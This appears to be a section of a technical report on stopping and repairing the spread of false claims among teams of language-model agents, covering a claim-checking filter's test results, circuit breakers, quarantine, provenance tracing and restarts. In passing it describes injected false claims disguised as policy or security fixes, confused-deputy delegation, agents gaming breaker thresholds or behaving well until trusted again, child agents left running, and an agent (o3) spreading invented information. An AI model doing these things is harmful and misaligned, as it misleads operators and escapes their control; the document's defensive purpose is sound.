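Trust rules and record checks will still let some bad messages through. The operator then has to keep the error from reaching more agents, and find and undo anything already based on it. Engineers developed most of the methods for this to handle crashed or overloaded services in ordinary distributed systems. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one defence directly on language-model agents.

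### Why errors outrun corrections

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. In an all-to-all group, it equals the number of neighbours each agent has. The ratio βρ/δ plays the same role as the reproduction factor R.

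When the researchers fitted the model to real runs, δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim. In the all-to-all layout, β was 0.37. For seven agents, that would give βρ = 0.37 × 6 ≈ 2.2, almost 90 times δ. Even if a defence made agents drop the claim in half of all rounds, β would have to fall below 0.5/6, or about 0.08, to stop the spread. The operator therefore has to make agents less likely to adopt false claims as well as quicker to correct them.

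The condition doesn't suit every network layout. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, yet a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues treat the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

They also planted an outdated notice about a data source in six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which gave it more authority than a message from another agent would have had.

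### Checks at handoffs

The simplest check is to require messages to follow a fixed form. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney on behalf of a contractor. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field is empty, so the booking agent has to ask. A form stops missing or malformed information, but not a false value of the right type.

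The defence in *From Spark to Fire* checks what messages claim. It sits between the agents and works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each outgoing message into separate claims.
2. Software compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. It passes those that follow from confirmed claims and blocks those that contradict them.
3. The remaining claims are uncertain. The lightest mode labels them and sends them on, the middle mode verifies only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest mode verifies them all against a knowledge base.
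4. If a message contains a blocked claim, the software returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of failed rewrites, it leaves the claim out.

The tests of the defence used false claims disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table shows how often the team's final result was free of the false claim. The figures without a defence are averages over three kinds of task, taken from a separate test of the same attacks.

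| Framework and disguise | No defence | Agents review their own messages | Lightest mode | Strictest mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, company policy | 1% | 5% | 85% | 95% |
| MetaGPT, security fix | 11% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, company policy | 2% | 6% | 97% | 100% |
| AutoGen, security fix | 1% | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| LangGraph, company policy | 0% | 1% | 58% | 85% |
| LangGraph, security fix | 1% | 1% | 77% | 77% |

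The defence made a large difference in every case, while asking agents to review their own messages had almost no effect. The defence was weakest in LangGraph, where a central coordinator passes messages to all the other agents. The paper's main figure, at least 89% of runs without infection, also includes runs with undisguised claims, which agents mostly rejected even without the defence.

Blocking mattered more than detection alone. In a test that removed one part of the defence at a time, 2.2% of results were clean with no defence, and 3.1% were clean when the software checked claims but didn't block or return them. Checking alone used almost five times as many tokens as no defence, for practically no benefit.

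A defence can also keep results clean by preventing the team from finishing. A rival method that judged whole messages kept 79% of results clean, but only 11% were both clean and usable. With Xie and colleagues' defence, 88% of results were both clean and usable in the lightest mode and 93% in the strictest. The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the lightest, and took over three and a half minutes.

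These results depend on what the system can verify. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a company may have no such reference for a new claim. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the filter, for example by making a false claim that nothing in the confirmed record contradicts.

### Limits on what one agent can affect

When a false claim passes the checks, the damage depends on what the agent that receives it is allowed to do. Suppose invoice agent A can pay invoices of up to $5,000 each without a second approval. This limit prevents a single large loss, but 20 false invoices of $5,000 still cost $100,000, so the company also needs a limit on A's daily total.

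Agents can get round such limits by asking one another for help. If C has no permission to pay suppliers, it may ask A to pay them, and A may assume someone has approved the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action, not just at the start of a task, and giving an agent fewer permissions each time another agent delegates work to it.

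An operator can limit an agent's messages as well as its money. If a third of the agent's messages would convince their recipients of a false claim, a program that verifies its claims after every two messages keeps the reproduction factor at about 0.67. The check also delays correct messages.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a failing service, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states:

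- **Closed.** Requests go through while the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open.** After too many failures within a set period, the breaker refuses requests immediately and starts a timer.
- **Half-open.** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

*Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, adds that later failures must not keep extending the timer, or the breaker might never test the service again. It also advises letting administrators open or close a breaker by hand.

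An ordinary circuit breaker counts failures that software can detect, such as error messages and timeouts. It would stay closed when agent B misreads a delivery record, because B's answer, "pay", arrives on time and in the right format. A breaker for language-model agents has to count wrong answers, so someone has to check a sample of the agents' answers.

Suppose the company verifies 20 of each agent's verdicts a week and opens an agent's breaker if three or more are wrong. If B's error rate rises to 30%, its breaker has a 96% chance of opening in the first week. But by then B may have sent 100 verdicts, 30 of them wrong, and opening the breaker doesn't correct those. There can also be false alarms. An agent with a normal error rate of 4% has a 4% chance of tripping its breaker in any week, so the chance that at least one of seven normal agents does is about 27%.

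For agents that deal with strangers, Reid and colleagues suggest breakers that limit how often an agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses its tools. These breakers can stop an agent caught in a loop, and they don't need correct answers to check the agent against. They don't stop a one-off harmful action, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that suitable thresholds are hard to set.

### Separate pools of resources

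One agent can also stop the others by using up a resource they share. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent makes a call whenever it would help with its own task, so the allowance runs out early and even the agents that made few calls have to stop.

Engineers divide a shared resource among agents so that one agent can't exhaust it. If the seven invoice agents share 7,000 model calls a day, one agent stuck in a loop can use them all and stop the other six. If each agent has its own limit of 1,000 calls, the other six can keep working. But a busy agent then can't use calls that another doesn't need.

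Separate budgets don't stop agents from sending false claims, because sending one takes very few calls. Separate memory helps more. In the AI Village, the empty contact file misled agent after agent because they all used the same file system. But agents with separate budgets and memory may still depend on the same model provider, and an outage there would stop them all.

### Quarantine and withdrawn credentials

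Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others. The operator stops delivering its messages, revokes its keys and removes its access to tools and shared files. This prevents new harm from that agent, but the others keep what they have already learned from it. The AI Village banned o3 after it had spread invented information for months.

An agent may also have started other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running unsupervised after their parent stops, so a shutdown has to reach them too. An automatic time limit on every agent stops any that the shutdown misses.

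Withdrawing or reducing an agent's permission works only if the agent checks for the change. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk, but they are less suitable for agents that run for months. Withdrawing trust from the issuer also invalidates the credentials of legitimate holders, as happened to DigiNotar's genuine customers.

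### When a defence spreads the failure

Retrying a failed request helps with brief faults, but it can make a slow service fail completely. Suppose the delivery database slows down and requests start to time out. If the database software, the agent's program and the model each try up to four times, one question can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Seven agents can then produce 448, which keeps the database slow and causes more timeouts, a pattern engineers call a retry storm.

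The usual remedies are to retry at only one level, wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that agents don't all retry at the same time. An open circuit breaker also helps, because it refuses requests without passing them on. A language-model agent may reword its question or ask another agent to look up the same record. A program that counts identical requests wouldn't count these as retries, so a limit on total requests is safer.

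Moving work away from a suspect agent can overload the rest. Suppose the seven agents also answer 700 supplier questions a day, and each can handle 120. The company can isolate one agent, because the other six would get about 117 questions each. If it isolates two, the remaining five get 140 each and fall behind. If their breakers count late answers as failures, those breakers open too, leaving no agents to answer questions.

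Quarantine can also break the guarantees of Byzantine agreement. Without signatures, the group needs all seven agents to tolerate two Byzantine ones. Suppose F and G are Byzantine, but false alarms lead the operator to isolate the honest agents B and C. The remaining five agents can tolerate only one Byzantine agent, but F and G are both still among them.

The consequences depend on the size of the quorum:

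- **Five replies.** F or G can block every decision by staying silent.
- **Four replies.** The three honest agents still can't decide without F or G.
- **Three replies.** The honest agents can decide alone, but F and G can now support "pay" with A and "hold" with D, so A and D reach opposite decisions.

The operator has to choose between stalled payments and contradictory ones. Isolating even one honest agent from the group of seven breaks the bound, because the remaining six can tolerate only one Byzantine agent, and F and G are both Byzantine. A group of nine could lose two honest agents and still tolerate two Byzantine ones. With signed messages and reliable time limits, five agents are enough to tolerate two Byzantine ones, but F and G would then need only one mistaken honest agent to win a majority vote, instead of the two they need in a group of seven.

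F and G could cause the false alarms themselves by accusing B and C. If the operator acts only when three agents make the same accusation, at least one accuser is honest, though it may be mistaken. Two conflicting messages signed by the same agent are much better evidence, unless someone has stolen its key.

If all seven agents are copies of one model, a badly printed delivery record could make them all fail their checks in the same week. To avoid isolating them all, the company can require a person's approval before it isolates a second agent. It can also keep the group at seven by replacing an isolated agent with a fresh one, provided that the replacement doesn't have the same fault.

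### Tracing what rests on a bad message

Repair starts with finding everything that the error has affected. Message provenance is a record of where each claim came from and what later claims and actions relied on it. In the original invoice cascade, B misread the delivery record and C, D and E copied its verdict. A provenance record would contain these entries:

| Entry | Relied on | After the company withdraws B's message |
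|---|---|---|
| C's "pay" | B's message | No support left |
| D's "pay" | B's and C's messages | No support left |
| E's "pay" | B's, C's and D's messages | No support left |
| "Hold" from A, F and G | The delivery record | Still supported |
| Payment, accounts entry and letter to the supplier | The four "pay" votes | Need to be undone or corrected |

A program can follow these links forward from B's message and mark every entry that has lost its support. If C had also checked the delivery record directly, its vote would need review but wouldn't automatically be rejected.

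Li and colleagues propose an audit trail that also covers memory. For each change in what an agent treats as true, it would show the evidence, the reliability of the source and whether the change should persist or spread. The claim record in *From Spark to Fire* is similar. An auditor can run that paper's software on old logs to look for the agent that introduced a false claim, even if the filter wasn't active at the time.

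The sources behind a message are harder to identify when a language model wrote it than when ordinary code produced it. A log that lists only the sources an agent cites will miss any others that influenced it. If the log lists everything in the agent's context, one bad message can cast doubt on all the agent's later work. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, which labels data with its origin and carries the label through every later stage. Taint tracing finds more of the affected work but gives people more false leads to check.

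### Restoring, cleaning and rechecking

The operator can restore an affected agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the bad message. Restoring one agent isn't enough if the error remains elsewhere. Suppose the company restores C to Monday's state, but Tuesday's false delivery report is still in the shared log. C will read the log and accept the claim again. The company therefore has to keep the affected agents paused while it cleans the shared memory.

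An agent may invent a false claim again after it is deleted, so it is often better to replace the claim with a correction that links to the evidence. Investigators may need the old entry, so it should be kept in an archive that the agents can't read. Summaries that repeat the claim should be corrected and archived in the same way, because they can preserve it after the original message is gone.

The company then has to recheck the decisions that lost their support. In ordinary software, it could replay the recorded messages without the bad one and get the correct state. But a language model may answer differently the second time for unrelated reasons, so a different verdict doesn't prove that the bad message caused the original verdict. For important decisions, a person should compare the new verdict with the documents.

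The later a false claim is corrected, the more work needs checking. Xie and colleagues counted how many rounds of work relied on a false claim before someone intervened. The average was 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. This count does not measure whether the agents would resist the correction.

Some actions can't be undone. D can correct the accounts and F can write to the supplier again, but A can't take back the money without help from the bank or the supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period during which either side can cancel. A one-day delay would let the company stop the false payment if it discovered B's mistake that afternoon.

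An agent can return in stages, like a breaker in the half-open state. B could first judge 50 old invoices with known answers, then work on new ones without its votes counting. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because an agent with a normal error rate of 4% has only a 13% chance of getting all 50 right. If the company allows up to four mistakes, that agent passes 95% of the time, while one with an error rate of 20% passes about 2% of the time. This test works for honest faults, but a hostile agent can behave well until it regains its vote, so the company should also replace the agent's keys and software.

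### Restarts on a schedule

All these repairs begin after someone has noticed a problem, but a Byzantine replica can appear normal. Castro and Liskov's 2002 system restarts replicas on a schedule, whether or not anyone has detected a fault. Only faults within the same short window count towards f, the maximum number of faulty replicas the system can tolerate.

Suppose each of seven replicas has a 1% chance of being taken over on any day, independently of the others. Without recovery, the chance that an attacker controls three or more after 30 days is about 27%. If every replica recovers fully each day, the chance of this happening at any time in the 30 days is about 0.1%.

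Each restart begins when a hardware timer hands control to a small monitoring program that an attacker can't change without physical access to the machine. The program saves the replica's state and checks the replica's code against a stored fingerprint. If the code is corrupt, the program can fetch a good copy from another replica. It then restarts the replica with the checked code. The replica issues new keys, and the other replicas reject messages that use the old ones, so an attacker can't keep impersonating it.

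The replica keeps its saved state and continues to process requests while it recovers. Castro and Liskov require this because most restarted replicas are healthy, and losing the state of one could push the number of faults above f, the maximum the system can tolerate. Wrongly quarantining a healthy replica carries the same risk. The system also discards entries with sequence numbers higher than a healthy replica could have, which limits the harm that a replica with corrupt state can do.

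The method carries over only partly to language-model agents. Castro and Liskov's replicas should all have the same state, so a damaged one can recover it from the others. Each invoice agent has its own notes, and no other agent has a correct copy of A's. If A restarts with its notes, it will be lenient again. The company could instead restart A from a list of exceptions that staff have approved, as it would to correct a single drifting agent. A restart also can't remove a weakness in the model, so an attacker could use the same false message again.

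### Who can act

A repair plan is useful only if someone has the authority to carry it out. Reid and colleagues sort controls by how many organisations govern the agents.

| Who governs the agents | Who can stop the failure | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation can stop any agent | The organisation can restore every agent and shared file |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Each can stop its own agents, and a shared platform can slow or pause all of them | Each can repair its own systems, but needs the others' help with payments and data that have left them |
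| Nobody governs the whole | Each organisation can stop its own agents or break off contact | Nobody can order a repair across the network |

A company that runs all seven invoice agents can use every method described above. Its main limit is human attention, since agents can produce more work than people can review. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the cases reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. They also say reviewers need the power to stop agents and reverse actions, not just approve or reject them.

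If suppliers' agents join under shared rules, no company can see the whole failure. B's owner may have a log of what B sent and C's owner may have a log of what C received, but nobody can connect the logs unless both use the same identities for the agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign its part of the record and that all of them agree on a response plan in advance. A shared platform can also run circuit breakers that first slow the agents down and then pause them. It should keep the thresholds secret, or agents could learn to stay just below them.

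In an open network, an organisation can treat every message as untrusted, limit its own agents and share warnings with organisations willing to act on them. But it can't make an agent it doesn't control discard a false claim or stop using a revoked key. Reid and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, no standards body had brought operators together to arrange a halt across platforms. It was also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt and interrupted other organisations' business.
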